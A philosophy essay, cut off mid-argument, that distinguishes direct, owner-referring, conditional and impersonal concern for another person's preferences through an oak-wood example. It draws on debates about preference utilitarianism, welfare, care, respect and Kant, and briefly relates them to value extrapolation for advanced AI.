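# Caring about what other people want: for its own sake, or because they want it, and what value extrapolation would preserve

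## Ways of caring about what someone else wants

People often care about what other people want. A widower tends the roses his wife loved, and a voter supports a swimming pool she will never use because her neighbours are keen on it. It is not obvious whether such a person values the thing itself or the other person's getting what they want. Moral philosophers have argued over the difference mainly in connection with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone's welfare. It also bears on proposals for what a very powerful AI should do on people's behalf. Most of the time nobody needs to settle the matter, because both kinds of caring lead to the same acts, but they lead to different acts when the other person changes their mind.

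Suppose Ann cares about Ben, and Ben wants an oak wood at the edge of their town to stay standing. Ann signs a petition to save it, gives money to the campaign and goes to the council meeting. Then Ben changes his mind and wants the oaks replaced with a meadow. What does Ann want now?

Ann may go on wanting the wood after Ben changes his mind. He drew her attention to it, but she has gradually come to value it herself. She has no more reason to drop it than she would have to give up opera because the friend who introduced her to it got tired of it. Ann's attitude is one of *direct concern*, which means that she values what Ben prefers for its own sake and would go on valuing it if he stopped preferring it.

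Or she may switch to the meadow along with him. In that case, she wanted all along for Ben to get what he prefers because he prefers it, and she cared about the wood only because he preferred it. This is *owner-referring concern*, where the owner of a preference is the person who has it.

Ann may also favour the meadow because she values the satisfaction of preferences as such, no matter whose they are. This is *impersonal concern for satisfaction*. Ben's change of mind does not distinguish this from owner-referring concern, since both now support choosing the meadow, but adding a second person can. Suppose Carla, a stranger to Ann, wants the wood more strongly than Ben now wants the meadow. If nobody else has a view, impersonal concern supports choosing the wood, while owner-referring concern still supports the meadow.

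One person can have all of these attitudes at once. Ann may love the oaks, be devoted to Ben and wish strangers well, in which case she will be torn if Ben changes his mind about the oaks. The labels therefore describe individual attitudes, and describe a whole person only in simple cases.

### Preferences and their satisfaction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. It is subjective because the ranking belongs to someone. "Ben prefers the wood to the meadow" is a claim about Ben, unlike "the wood is better than the meadow". Because preferences are comparative, campaigning for the wood does not show that Ben ranked it above the meadow. If the alternative was a car park, and a meadow has only now become possible, he may have ranked the meadow first all along.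 The example therefore has to stipulate that Ben used to rank the wood above the meadow and now ranks the meadow above the wood.

The *object* of a preference is what a person ranks. Economists commonly take objects to be bundles of goods, while most philosophers take them to be propositions. The encyclopedia entry gives a reason for using propositions. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture, so she cares about the result and not the goods. The object of Ben's first preference is therefore a state of affairs, namely that the oak wood stay standing. It need not include anything about Ben.

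A preference is *satisfied* when the person has it and its object obtains, which is the definition Van Weelden (2018) gives for desires in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*. If the object does not obtain, the preference is frustrated. Satisfaction in this sense does not require the person to feel content. If Ben emigrates, goes on wanting the wood to stand and never hears of it again, his preference is satisfied for as long as the oaks are there. If the council felled the oaks years ago but a neighbour writes to him every spring that they are in leaf, he is content but his preference is frustrated.

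Satisfaction thus depends on both Ben's mind and the world, so someone who wants to bring it about can change the facts to fit his preference or change his preference to fit the facts. Zinke makes this point in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* about preference utilitarianism, the theory that an action is morally good if and only if it maximizes overall preference satisfaction. Suppose the council has already voted for the meadow while Ben still wants the wood. If Ann values only the satisfaction of Ben's preference, she could try to persuade him to want the meadow instead. Persuading him wouldn't help her if she values the wood, and she would lose an ally.

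### Valuing something as an end

Each of the three attitudes concerns what Ann values as an end. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, call this *final value*, the value a thing has for its own sake rather than for the sake of something else. One way to find it is to keep asking why something is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking, at some point the only answer left is that something just is good, and its goodness does not derive from anything further.

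Suppose someone asks Ann, while she is still collecting signatures for the oaks, why she is doing it. If her concern is direct, her final reason is the wood itself. If her concern is owner-referring, she has one further reason, which is that Ben would get what he prefers, and that is her final reason.

They might also end somewhere else. Perhaps Ben has promised to paint her house if the wood survives, or she expects his vote when her own cause comes before the council. Then neither the wood nor Ben's getting his way has final value for her, and she would drop both for a better offer. Helping for reward or in trade is common and often useful, but it is not a way of caring about what someone else wants, so it can be set aside. The helping that remains is close to altruism, which *Altruism* (Kraut, 2025) defines as behaviour motivated by a desire to benefit another person for that person's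 sake. The match is not exact, because what Ben prefers may not benefit him. The meadow may give him hay fever, for example.

It also matters why Ben wanted the wood. Suppose he wanted it only for the sake of the nightingales, and switched on learning that they would do better in the meadow. Then he has changed only his belief about the means to the same end. If Ann had come to care about the nightingales too, she would switch with him out of direct concern for them, so her switching would not prove that she values his getting his way. The example separates the attitudes cleanly only if Ben wanted the wood as an end and then stopped.

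Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that a thing can be valued for its own sake because of its relation to something else, not only because of what it is like in itself. For example, an admirer of Princess Diana may value a dress just because it was hers. One could object that the dress is then only a means of feeling connected to her. They reply that the wish for a connection may explain how the admirer came to value the dress without making the valuing instrumental, since the admirer does not simply find the dress useful for some purpose. That seems right, and it allows for a further attitude, *conditional concern*, in which Ann values the wood itself as an end, but only on condition that Ben prefers it. Like owner-referring concern, it ends when Ben's preference does, but its object is the wood.

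### Whose desire moves the helper

Even if Ann acts on her own desires in all of these cases, those desires can be about what Ben wants. Schmid (2010), in *Philosophical Egoism*, distinguishes whose desire it is from what it is about. He grants that many people have "other-directed" desires, which aim at someone else's good, but he denies that helping always requires one. On his account, an intention has to be the agent's own, but the desire that motivates it can be another person's. In his example, a passer-by saw the economist Herbert Gintis standing with his suitcases before a closed door, unable to find the button. She pressed it for him and walked on without waiting for thanks. Schmid thinks that if asked why, she would most naturally say "because he couldn't find it", and would not mention any desire of her own.

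Schmid considers the reply that the helper is giving only a justification, not her motive. To rule this out, he adds a colleague of hers who stands closer to the button, knows how it works and does nothing. Both had the same justification for stepping in, so the question of why she acted and he didn't is about motive. Schmid expects she would still say that Gintis wanted to get in and her colleague didn't bother.

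This evidence is rather weak. It consists of what people would naturally say, and Schmid knows of no psychological research on the point. People also don't mention their own desires when they are plainly acting on them. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, whom Van Weelden quotes, observed that someone acting on his own desire usually thinks about what is desirable in the thing, not about his desire for it. So we would expect the passer-by not to mention her own wants, whether or not she had any.

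Pettit and Smith also held that, to take somebody else's desire into account, an agent must bring it into the foreground and consider it as a desire. This second half of their observation is more useful for telling Ann's attitudes apart. With owner-referring concern, Ann has to think about Ben and what he prefers, whereas with direct concern she thinks about oaks, just as Ben does at the council meeting.

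### Two readings of "Ann wants what Ben wants"

While Ben still wants the wood, "Ann wants what Ben wants" is true of Ann on any of the three attitudes, because the sentence has two readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* explains this kind of ambiguity with W. V. Quine's standard example, "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". On the *de dicto* reading, Ralph believes merely that there are spies, and "someone" falls inside the scope of what he believes. On the *de re* reading, there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy, and "someone" falls outside that scope.

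Ann's case works in the same way. Read *de re*, the sentence means that there is a particular thing Ben wants, and Ann wants it too. Read *de dicto*, it means that Ann wants Ben to get whatever he wants. With *p* standing for any state of affairs, the attitudes involve the following:

- Direct concern: there is some *p* such that Ben prefers *p* and Ann wants *p*.
- Owner-referring concern: Ann wants that, for every *p*, if Ben prefers *p*, then *p*.
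- Impersonal concern: Ann wants that, for every person *x* and every *p*, if *x* prefers *p*, then *p*.

Owner-referring concern is tied to a particular person but not to a particular thing wanted, while impersonal concern is tied to neither. The formulas are only approximate. Because people's preferences conflict, impersonal concern can be satisfied only to a degree. The first formula is too weak, since it fits a botanist who wants the oaks to stand but has never heard of Ben. Direct concern also requires that Ann value the wood as an end, and in the cases of interest she came to do so through Ben.

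The encyclopedia entry also tests whether a sentence stays true when one description of a thing is swapped for another. Suppose Ben has changed his mind and now wants a meadow, but Ann has not heard. On the *de dicto* reading, she wants what Ben wants, but it does not follow that she wants a meadow, and she is still petitioning for the oaks.

The same ambiguity affects the phrase "valuing his preferences for their own sake", which is common in discussions of altruism. It can mean valuing the objects of Ben's preferences, such as the wood, or valuing the satisfaction of his preferences as such. Literally, it would mean valuing the fact that he has them, as Ann might be fond of Ben for loving oaks, but writers seldom intend that. The first two meanings need separate names because only someone who values the satisfaction has a reason to switch to the meadow when Ben does.

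Philosophers have had trouble with the wording too. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, debated whether a preference utilitarian should place value in the objects of preferences or in their satisfaction. They contrasted a participant, who adopts other people's preferences, with a spectator, who wishes everyone well from a distance. They wrote that, for the spectator, wishing you well "does not mean that I want what you want". McNaughton and Garrard (1996), commenting on the paper, had to clarify that this must mean the spectator does not necessarily want the things you want. It cannot mean that he does not want your wants to be met, they wrote, because wanting them met is what distinguishes the satisfaction interpretation.

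The participant has something like direct concern for what everybody prefers. The spectator, who wants everybody's wishes fulfilled in van Roojen's (1996) summary, has impersonal concern. Neither has a special interest in one person, so the contrast leaves out owner-referring concern, which is probably the most common kind among friends and families. McNaughton and Garrard also doubted that identifying with someone must lead to wanting what he wants. They suggested that sympathy may require only coming to share his feelings. Ann could feel Ben's disappointment keenly when the council votes against him and still see no value in oaks.

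### Value extrapolation

Value extrapolation is the proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the refrigerator, so you bring the lemonade because he would ask for it if he knew. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an extremely advanced AI extrapolate the wants of all existing humans and act where those extrapolated wants agree. If Ann's direct concern survives extrapolation, it counts in favour of the wood whatever Ben would come to want. Her owner-referring concern, however, favours neither wood nor meadow until someone establishes whether it refers to Ben's current or extrapolated preferences, and what those preferences are.

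## What is valued when a preference is satisfied

Someone who asks Ann why she wants the oak wood to stand may be asking what she values as an end, which could be the wood itself or the compound fact that Ben prefers the wood and has it. Or they may be asking on what condition she values it, and in particular whether she would stop if Ben lost interest. "For its own sake" answers only the first question, but "because Ben wants it" could answer either, which is probably why people take the two phrases for opposites.

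The answers combine in four ways:

| | Whatever Ben thinks of it | Only on condition that Ben wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann values the object | Direct concern: Ann values the wood's standing, and would go on valuing it if Ben came to prefer the meadow. | Conditional concern: Ann values the wood's standing as an end, but only while Ben prefers it. |
| Ann values Ben's preference together with its fulfilment | Owner-referring concern: Ann values Ben's getting what he prefers, which is the wood now and would be the meadow if he changed his mind. | Ann values Ben's getting what he prefers, but only while Ben himself cares about getting his way. |

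In the last cell, the condition has to be that Ben cares about getting his way as such. His preferring the wood can't be the condition, because the satisfaction of his preference already includes it. But he could care a great deal about oaks and not at all about whether he gets what he prefers. Ann's concern would then lapse although he still prefers the wood. Few people's concern is likely to work like this, but the possibility matters for one argument about welfare. Impersonal concern for satisfaction belongs with owner-referring concern, with everybody in Ben's place.

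### Valuing the wood for its own sake because Ben wants it

If Ann's concern is conditional, she values the wood for its own sake, but only because Ben wants it. She is not using the wood to bring about anything else, and if someone asks what is good about it, she will talk about the age of the oaks and the light under them in May. She would still lose interest in it if Ben lost interest. This is consistent because valuing the wood for its own sake contrasts with valuing it for a further goal, such as timber, and Ben's wanting it is a condition on her valuing it rather than a further goal.

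The attitude is fairly common. A father who has never liked sport may spend years at his daughter's swimming competitions and come to care about a well-timed turn. When she gives up swimming, he never watches another race. A sceptic could say that he only ever wanted her to have what she wanted. This is hard to disprove from the fact that he stopped watching, because conditional and owner-referring concern both end when her preference does.

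The two kinds of concern differ while the preference lasts. Suppose the council votes for the meadow. If Ann's concern is owner-referring, she could still get what she values by persuading Ben to want the meadow, as in the case based on Zinke's point. If her concern is conditional, persuading him would not get her what she values, because the oaks would still go and she would only stop minding.

In *Värde grundat på preferens*, a Swedish essay giving his side of the debate with Jan Österberg, Rabinowicz (1996) distinguished the features for which we value a thing, which we point to when we justify our judgement, from whatever gives the thing its value. In his chess analogy, whether a move is legal depends on the move and the position on the board, but its legality is grounded in the social convention that upholds the rules. A player who wants to show that she may castle points to her unmoved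 king and rook and doesn't mention the convention. In Ann's case, the oaks' features correspond to the position on the board, and Ben's preference corresponds to the convention.

The analogy suits conditional concern better than it suits Rabinowicz's own theory. A change in the convention could make the move illegal, just as a change in Ben's preference would make Ann stop valuing what he had wanted. But Rabinowicz holds, as the philosopher Sven Danielsson pointed out to him, that things would keep their value even if people's preferences were different.

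### Rabinowicz and Österberg on preference utilitarianism

Rabinowicz used a rainforest to illustrate the choice between valuing the object of a preference and valuing the preference's satisfaction. People want the rainforest preserved, and not only as a means to something else. The value could lie in the rainforest's survival or in people getting what they want. Given that they want it preserved, they get what they want exactly when it survives, but these are still different facts because people could have wanted something else.

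The satisfaction interpretation of preference utilitarianism places value in people's getting what they want, while the object interpretation places it in the things they want. Rabinowicz credits Österberg, who held the satisfaction interpretation, with noticing the difference. Rabinowicz defended the object interpretation, but argued only that if preference utilitarianism is reasonable at all, it is more reasonable on that interpretation. He counted only preferences for things people want for their own sake. He also allowed the theory to use the preferences people would have if they were rational, knew the facts and had thought the matter over.

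The benevolent spectator is the model behind the satisfaction interpretation, and the participant, who takes over other people's preferences, is the model behind the object interpretation. Rabinowicz traces the participant to David Hume, who based morality on sympathy. He connects the spectator to Immanuel Kant, though he admits that this simplifies a lot. Kant held that the particular things we happen to want have no unconditional value. Someone who agrees with this but, unlike Kant, places the value in the fulfilment of the will ends up close to the satisfaction interpretation.

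Rabinowicz's main argument for the object interpretation rests on the idea that what a moral theory counts as valuable should connect with what motivates people to act, at least where nobody else is affected and the agent is rational, informed and has thought carefully. Suppose someone wants to understand relativity theory out of pure curiosity. On the object interpretation, her understanding it has value, and that is what she wants. On the satisfaction interpretation, only the fulfilment of her desire has value, and she may be indifferent to that, because she wants to understand the theory without the condition that she wants to.

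Rabinowicz adds an argument adapted from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop who criticized the view that people pursue only their own pleasure. If someone's only preference were that her preferences be satisfied, she would have no other preferences to satisfy. The satisfaction interpretation therefore requires us to have ordinary wants, but implies that the things we ordinarily want have no value. Rabinowicz also finds it hard to understand why getting what we want should matter if everything we want is worthless.

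He also thinks the object interpretation is closer to common sense, because it allows for as many values as there are kinds of things that people, on reflection, want as ends. Some of these need not be good for anyone in particular, such as equality, the variety of species, or beautiful landscapes in uninhabited places.

Butler's point and the point about worthless objects are both arguments against treating satisfaction as the *only* thing of value. Rabinowicz says this too, and he grants that people getting what they want could be one value among others, and that many people do care about it separately. Ann can therefore accept both arguments and keep her owner-referring concern for Ben. She has other ends of her own, and Ben supplies the wants she hopes to see fulfilled.

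The participant faces a version of John Rawls's objection to utilitarianism. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously, because it merges everyone's desires into one system. If Ann adopts Ben's wish for a meadow and Carla's stronger wish for the wood, it seems she must treat their quarrel as a conflict between two wishes of her own and let the stronger one win. Rabinowicz replies that people don't resolve their own conflicts this way either. Someone torn between ambition and a friend's needs can't simply measure which desire is stronger. The preferences that a participant adopts can likewise remain separate dimensions of what she wants. This reply does seem to keep Ben and Carla distinct, but Rabinowicz admits that heterogeneous preferences sometimes can't be combined at all, and in such cases Ann could not use the theory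 to decide what to do.

### The symposium at Brown University

In 1996, several philosophers discussed the English version of the debate in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, an online forum at Brown University. They mainly criticized the link between the two models and the two interpretations.

McNaughton and Garrard (1996) thought the link weakest in the spectator's case. Detaching herself from her own concerns teaches her what to leave out of account, but not what to include. She wants everyone's life to go well, but she could still believe that a good life consists in having certain goods, whether or not people want them. It is also unclear why, if she no longer sees any reason to care about oaks, she should see a reason to care whether Ben gets his oaks, as the satisfaction interpretation requires.

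They suggested a simpler source for the satisfaction interpretation. Utilitarians hold that only welfare matters. If welfare consists in having one's preferences satisfied, then only that satisfaction matters, whatever the preferences are for. Nobody has to adopt another person's point of view to reach that conclusion. On this account, the object interpretation is not a form of utilitarianism, since it can attach value to things that do nothing for anyone's welfare.

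van Roojen (1996) reached a similar verdict by asking why anyone would hold the object interpretation. One obvious reason is a belief that nobody judges value better than people themselves do, in which case anyone who wants to know what is valuable should defer to them. Preferences then serve as evidence.

This fits many real cases of coming to care about something through someone else. Ann may trust Ben's eye for landscape and value the oaks because his liking them suggests that they are worth valuing. Her concern for the oaks is then direct, and Ben's preference is her evidence that they are worth valuing. If he changes his mind, she may well reconsider whether they are, as she would reconsider her view of an illness if a good doctor revised the diagnosis. She would not reconsider if a bang on the head had changed his mind. If her concern were conditional on his preference, even that kind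 of change could be enough to end it.

Together, the criticisms break the link between the models and the interpretations, but they don't refute either interpretation. Someone who has a desire still has a different point of view from someone who takes account of it from outside, and this difference doesn't depend on an ideal spectator or participant.

### Foreground and background

According to Pettit and Smith, one's own desires usually stay in the background of deliberation, while other people's have to come into the foreground. This contrast also supports Rabinowicz's argument about motivation, and he cites their paper together with the philosopher Stephen Darwall's remark that "Desires are for their objects". For example, someone who wants to understand relativity theory thinks about space and time.

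Mark Schroeder makes a parallel claim about reasons for action. In his example, Ronnie and Bradley are both invited to a party where there will be dancing. This is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, because Ronnie likes dancing and Bradley can't stand it. For Schroeder, Ronnie's reason is simply that there will be dancing, and his desire is a background condition that explains why this is a reason for him. The desire would have to be part of the reason only if every fact needed to explain why something is a reason were also part of that reason. A review of Schroeder's book *Slaves of the Passions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses this as the "No Background Conditions" view, which Schroeder rejects.

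Van Weelden supports Schroeder by appealing to Ronnie's psychology. The chance to dance attracts Ronnie, and he would need unusual attitudes to be attracted by the more complicated prospect of both wanting to dance and dancing. The point has some force but is not decisive, because people often leave out parts of their reasons that are too obvious to think about. The reviewer, who was sympathetic to desire-based theories of reasons, also resisted Schroeder's argument.

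Even if Schroeder is wrong about reasons in general, the structure he describes is possible, and conditional concern has that structure, except that the desire belongs to another person. Ben's preference explains why the oaks matter to Ann without itself being something that matters to her. She had to learn of it at some point, and she would need to notice if it ended. But while she is checking the petition for spelling mistakes or arguing with a forester about drainage, she can think only about oaks. So it seems too strong to say that Ann must always think about Ben's desire in order to act because of it. Pettit and Smith could answer that she is by then acting on a desire of her own, which happens to depend on his. If so, their claim holds for owner-referring concern, and conditional concern counts as one of the agent's own desires.

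### Van Weelden's argument for the object view

Van Weelden moved the debate from utilitarianism to welfare. He asked what is good for Ben when Ben wants the wood to stand and it does. On the *object view*, what is good for Ben is that the wood stands. On the *satisfaction view*, which Van Weelden calls the combo view, it is the combination of his wanting the wood to stand and the wood standing. The question is only about Ben's good, but if the argument works, it might seem to show what Ann should care about.

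He begins by conceding that the two views can agree completely about how well off everyone is. On both views, Ben gains the same amount whenever one of his desires is satisfied, so we can't choose between them by comparing how well off people are.

The object view and the satisfaction view disagree about what is good for a person and what makes it good. In Van Weelden's example, Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner. On the object view, the meeting is good for her because she wants it. On the satisfaction view, the combination of her desire and the meeting is good for her, not the meeting alone, and the combination is good for her whether or not she desires it.

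Such disagreements can matter even when the theories reach the same verdicts, as Van Weelden shows with a deliberately silly theory. Suppose that something is good for a person if and only if Shatner wants it for her, and that Shatner wants everybody to have exactly what they desire. This theory agrees with both desire theories about everyone's welfare, but it is still absurd because it gives the wrong explanation of why things are good for people.

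The next premise is that a desire theory ought to preserve whatever is attractive about subjective theories of welfare. Philosophers disagree about what that is, so Van Weelden tries two accounts. He favours the one whose central idea is that people can make things good for themselves by caring about them. The other, which he takes from Wayne Sumner, holds that nothing can be good for a person unless she has, or under suitable conditions would have, a favourable attitude towards it. This is meant to stop a theory from counting something as good for a person who is indifferent to it.

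According to Van Weelden, the satisfaction view fails on both accounts. Evangeline doesn't make meeting Shatner good for her by wanting it, because on this view the meeting is not what is good for her. What is good for her is the pair of wanting to meet him and meeting him, and she doesn't make that good by wanting it either, because it would be good for her even if she didn't want it. She may also be indifferent to the pair, since she may be keen to meet Shatner but never have thought of wanting the combination.

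Van Weelden concludes that the satisfaction view is really an objective theory. It works like a list of things that are good for people whatever their attitudes to them, with satisfied desire as the only item. He calls this the problem of creeping objectivism. Some philosophers already include satisfied desire on a longer list of goods, so a list with nothing else on it is not far-fetched.

A regress follows if a defender replies that the pair is good for Evangeline because she also wants her desires to be satisfied. It must then be good for her that this higher desire is satisfied, and explaining why would take a still higher desire, and so on. Many people also lack the higher desire, like the Ben who cares about oaks and not about getting his way. It would be strange if that indifference determined whether the wood was good for him.

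One explanation Van Weelden considers for the continued popularity of the satisfaction view is an objection to the object view. Some philosophers, including Österberg, object that the object view makes a thing's value depend on somebody's attitude, which is outside the thing. Van Weelden replies that this is no surprise, because value *for* someone involves a relation to a person on any theory. This reply seems right, and it fits Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's earlier finding that a thing can have final value because of its relation to something else.

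The other explanation concerns timing. Suppose Elon wants humans to colonise Mars but has stopped wanting it by the time they do. The object view seems to imply that the colony is still good for him, which is hard to accept. Van Weelden replies that defenders of either view can require the desire and its object to exist at the same time, so the case favours neither view.

He also considers whether we could give up the categories of subjective and objective. He thinks this would be drastic, since every theory of welfare would then be a list of objective goods.

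Even if these replies succeed, his conclusion depends on wanting a subjective theory, and a defender of the satisfaction view could accept the label "objective" without much difficulty. On her theory, Evangeline's good still varies with what Evangeline wants, and nothing counts towards it unless Evangeline gets something she wants. The worry that Evangeline's good could leave her cold is particularly weak here, because half of the pair is a meeting she longs for, even if she has never thought about the pair itself. The objection that she doesn't make anything good by wanting it is harder to answer.

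The label is also less informative than it looks, because critics have applied it to both sides. Torbjörn Tännsjö objected to Rabinowicz that the *object* interpretation is an objective list combined with a theory of where values come from. He was looking at what is on the list, which includes rainforests and need not include preferences. Van Weelden looks at why each item is on the list, and the object view's explanation does refer to preferences. Both descriptions are accurate, so the charge of objectivism can count against either view only once we have decided whether the contents or the explanation matters more. Van Weelden's case for the explanation rests largely on the Shatner theory. That example shows that a bad explanation can be reason enough to reject a theory whose verdicts are correct, but the satisfaction view's explanation, that it is good for people to get what they want,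 is hardly absurd.

The choice between the two views often makes little difference in recent work on welfare. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, defends a theory on which things are good for people who are disposed to take pleasure in them. He finds the object view more natural and writes as if it were true, but adds that nothing important in his argument depends on this assumption. We would expect this if the two views agree about everyone's level of welfare.

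### From Ben's good to Ann's concern

The choice matters more for Ann, because what she values affects what she does. Does Van Weelden's argument give her a reason to value the oaks rather than Ben getting what he prefers?

The argument doesn't seem to apply to Ann, because it relies on Evangeline herself caring about meeting Shatner and typically not about the pair. Van Weelden grants that a "benevolent and impartial angel" looking at Evangeline from outside might well value the pair, but he sets the angel aside because a theory of Evangeline's good should follow what matters to Evangeline. Ann also looks at Ben from outside, though unlike the angel she is partial to him. It isn't odd for her to want Ben to get what he prefers, although it might be odd for Ben to spend much time wanting that for himself. Rabinowicz's argument about motivation doesn't cover Ann either, since he limited it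 to cases where nobody but the agent is affected.

The object view is compatible even with Ann's owner-referring concern. If Ann wants Ben to get what he prefers, the object of her desire is the satisfaction of his preferences. The object view then implies that it is good for Ann that Ben gets what he prefers. Someone can therefore hold the object view of everybody's welfare and want nothing for her friends except that they get what they prefer.

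Van Roojen describes how the object view of welfare could still shape what a kind person wants. The things people desire may be parts of their good, much as John Stuart Mill allowed virtue to be part of the happiness of those who desire it. A benevolent observer would then want those things, and not merely as a means, because in wanting them she would be wanting part of someone's good. If the wood's standing is part of Ben's good and Ann wishes him well, she has a reason to want, as an end, that the wood stand. If it is part of his good only because he wants it, her concern for it is conditional on his wanting it.

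This is a plausible account of how kindness can lead to conditional concern, but it doesn't show that kindness must take that form. "Ann wants what is good for Ben" is ambiguous in the same way as "Ann wants what Ben wants". She may want the particular things that are good for him, such as the wood, or she may want him to have whatever is good for him. In the second case her final reason is again a fact about Ben, that he has what is good for him, and the wood matters only because it currently makes that true. Ann could use a theory of Ben's welfare to work out which things are good for him, but not which of these two attitudes to have towards them.

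The phrase "for Ben's sake" also leaves open whether Ann wants the oaks to stand or wants Ben to get what he prefers. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, argues that a desire has both an object and a "target", the person for whose sake someone has it. A parent who wants her child to win an award can want it for the child's sake or for her own. Ann's two possible desires have different objects, the oaks standing and Ben getting what he prefers, but she can have either one for Ben's sake.

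## Caring about preferences because one cares about the person

Barrett's distinction between the object of a desire and its target leaves open what it takes to want something for another person's sake. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, begins with what it is to care for someone. If Ann cares for Ben, she wants his life to go well, both as an end and for his sake. In Darwall's terms, the direct object of her desire is Ben's good, and the indirect object is Ben himself.

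Darwall argues that someone can want a person's good as an end without wanting it for that person's sake, so the indirect object does add something. He adapts a case from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people can come to want money even when it is no use to them, because they associate it with other things they want. Darwall points out that a desire for someone's welfare could arise the same way, or on a whim. A clerk might have handled Ben's benefit claims for so long that she now wants his life to go well, much as she wants her columns to add up. She isn't hoping to gain anything from it, so his welfare has final value for her, but she doesn't care about Ben.

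If Ben fell seriously ill, the clerk might feel disappointed or frustrated, as people do when they don't get what they want, but someone who cared about him would be sad for him. Darwall argues that an unfulfilled desire can't by itself explain that sadness. He adds that we explain why a person wants a friend's good by saying she cares about the friend, never the other way round. A sceptic could reply that care is just a larger set of desires and dispositions to feel things. Even if that is so, the clerk would lack most of the set, so wanting someone's good as an end is not the same as caring about him.

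The clerk could equally have come to want Ben to get whatever he prefers. Her attitude would then fit the definition of owner-referring concern exactly. Ann values the same thing, but out of concern for Ben, and her attitude is presumably warmer.

### Care and respect

It is less clear that caring about Ben should make Ann care about his preferences. Darwall defines a person's good as what one ought to want for him insofar as one cares about him, and he thinks this can differ a great deal from what the person himself wants. Someone with depression may prefer to stay in bed even though he knows he would enjoy an evening with friends more. If they tell him that going out would be better for him, he may agree and ask why that matters. Darwall thinks he is mistaken but not contradicting himself, since he fails to see a reason that his friends, who care about him, can see.

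One could object that this definition is backwards, since caring about someone surely means responding to what is good for him, which must already be settled. Darwall replies with the example of a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. Darwall can't see what they could be disagreeing about except whether to want the illusion for his sake. An opponent could answer that they disagree about what is good for him, and that the question of what to want comes afterwards. The example seems to show that a person's good is partly a matter of what somebody ought to want, but not that the definition has to involve care.

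The difference between care and preference doesn't depend on the definition, though. Darwall describes a toddler who refuses to eat broccoli. His refusal gives his parents a reason only insofar as it indicates what would be good or bad for him, for example that eating it would make him miserable. When he grows up, what he wants matters in itself, and parents who still consider only his good are being paternalistic. Darwall attributes this to *respect*. When we respect someone, we respond to him as a person who runs his own life, while when we care for him, we respond to him as someone whose life can go well or badly. Grill makes the same distinction in *Respect for what?*, with care directed at a person's wellbeing and respect at his will.

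So if Ann merely cared about Ben, in Darwall's sense, she would have no reason to want him to get his meadow unless it did him good. To give his preference independent weight, she has to respect him as well. Darwall draws a similar conclusion about utilitarianism. Its founders appealed to universal benevolence, but he thinks later versions that count preferences make more sense as a principle of equal respect.

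But respect in Darwall's sense may not require much of Ann. He writes that a person's preferences give others reasons to *permit* her to pursue them. Ann could respect Ben's preference by not obstructing his campaign, without giving up her Saturdays for it.

### Making other people's ends one's own

Immanuel Kant did ask for this further step. Noggle (1999), in *Kantian Respect and Particular Persons*, explains that Kantian respect has a negative and a positive side. We must not use people for purposes they could not share, and their ends "must as far as possible be my ends also". Kant excluded immoral ends, and he distinguished ends, which a person has chosen or "set", from mere desires. On Noggle's reading, a person adopts as ends those desires that pass rational and moral scrutiny. People deserve respect for their capacity to do this, and that respect "rubs off" on the ends they set. Noggle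 cites the Kant scholar Thomas Hill, on whose reading one values another person's end because that person has adopted it.

Kant's wording suggests that this is conditional rather than owner-referring concern. If Ben's end is that the wood stay standing, and his end becomes Ann's, then that is her end too. It became hers because he adopted it, and it presumably stops being hers when he gives it up. But Kant also describes the duty more generally, as striving to further the ends of others, which sounds more like wanting people to get whatever they have set out to get.

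The two descriptions are compatible. A foster parent may resolve to love whichever child arrives, but once a child comes, she loves that child rather than loving the fact that she kept her resolution. Similarly, Ann could follow a general principle about other people's ends and thereby come to have the particular end of saving an oak wood.

Korsgaard's *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021) supports the conditional reading. She holds that we normally show that we value people by giving value to the things they choose or have an interest in. She thinks most of the things we pursue are not valuable in themselves, but that we treat them as good enough to act for. In doing so, we claim a standing to make things worth pursuing by choosing them.

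Critics have asked why Ann couldn't claim this standing for herself and deny it to Ben. Korsgaard compares the standing to citizenship. If Ann says she may vote because she is a citizen, she can't add that Ben's citizenship gives him no such right. Valuing an admirable property in herself, such as intelligence, would be different, because someone could conceivably cherish her own intelligence and be indifferent to everyone else's. The comparison works if Ann is making a claim when she pursues her ends. If she says that she simply wants certain things and has never supposed that her wanting them makes them good, it is harder to see what commits her to Ben's ends.

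The voting comparison also helps explain why it can be wrong to satisfy Ben's preference by changing it. Korsgaard likens force to taking away someone's vote, and coercion and deception to tampering with their ballot. If the council had approved the meadow and Ann tricked Ben into wanting it, his preference would be satisfied, but she would have interfered with the standing that made his preference matter. She could still try to convince him honestly.

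Kant's duty is owed to everyone, so it explains why Ann should take an interest in what people want but not why she should take a special interest in Ben. Carla sets ends too, and if she wants the wood while Ben now wants the meadow, Ann has to take both wishes into account. Noggle complains that Kantian respect resembles a mass mailing to anonymous "occupants". Ann would be respecting Ben as one rational agent among many rather than as the particular man who loved those oaks.

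### From respecting people to respecting their preferences

The step from respecting Ben to respecting what he prefers needs an argument. Noggle discusses Lawrence Haworth's suggestion that utilitarians could treat persons as the more basic value, and respect a preference as a way of respecting the person who has it. But Noggle points out that a person has many things that nobody else needs to respect or promote, such as an overdrawn bank account, a bad hangover or an obnoxious dog.

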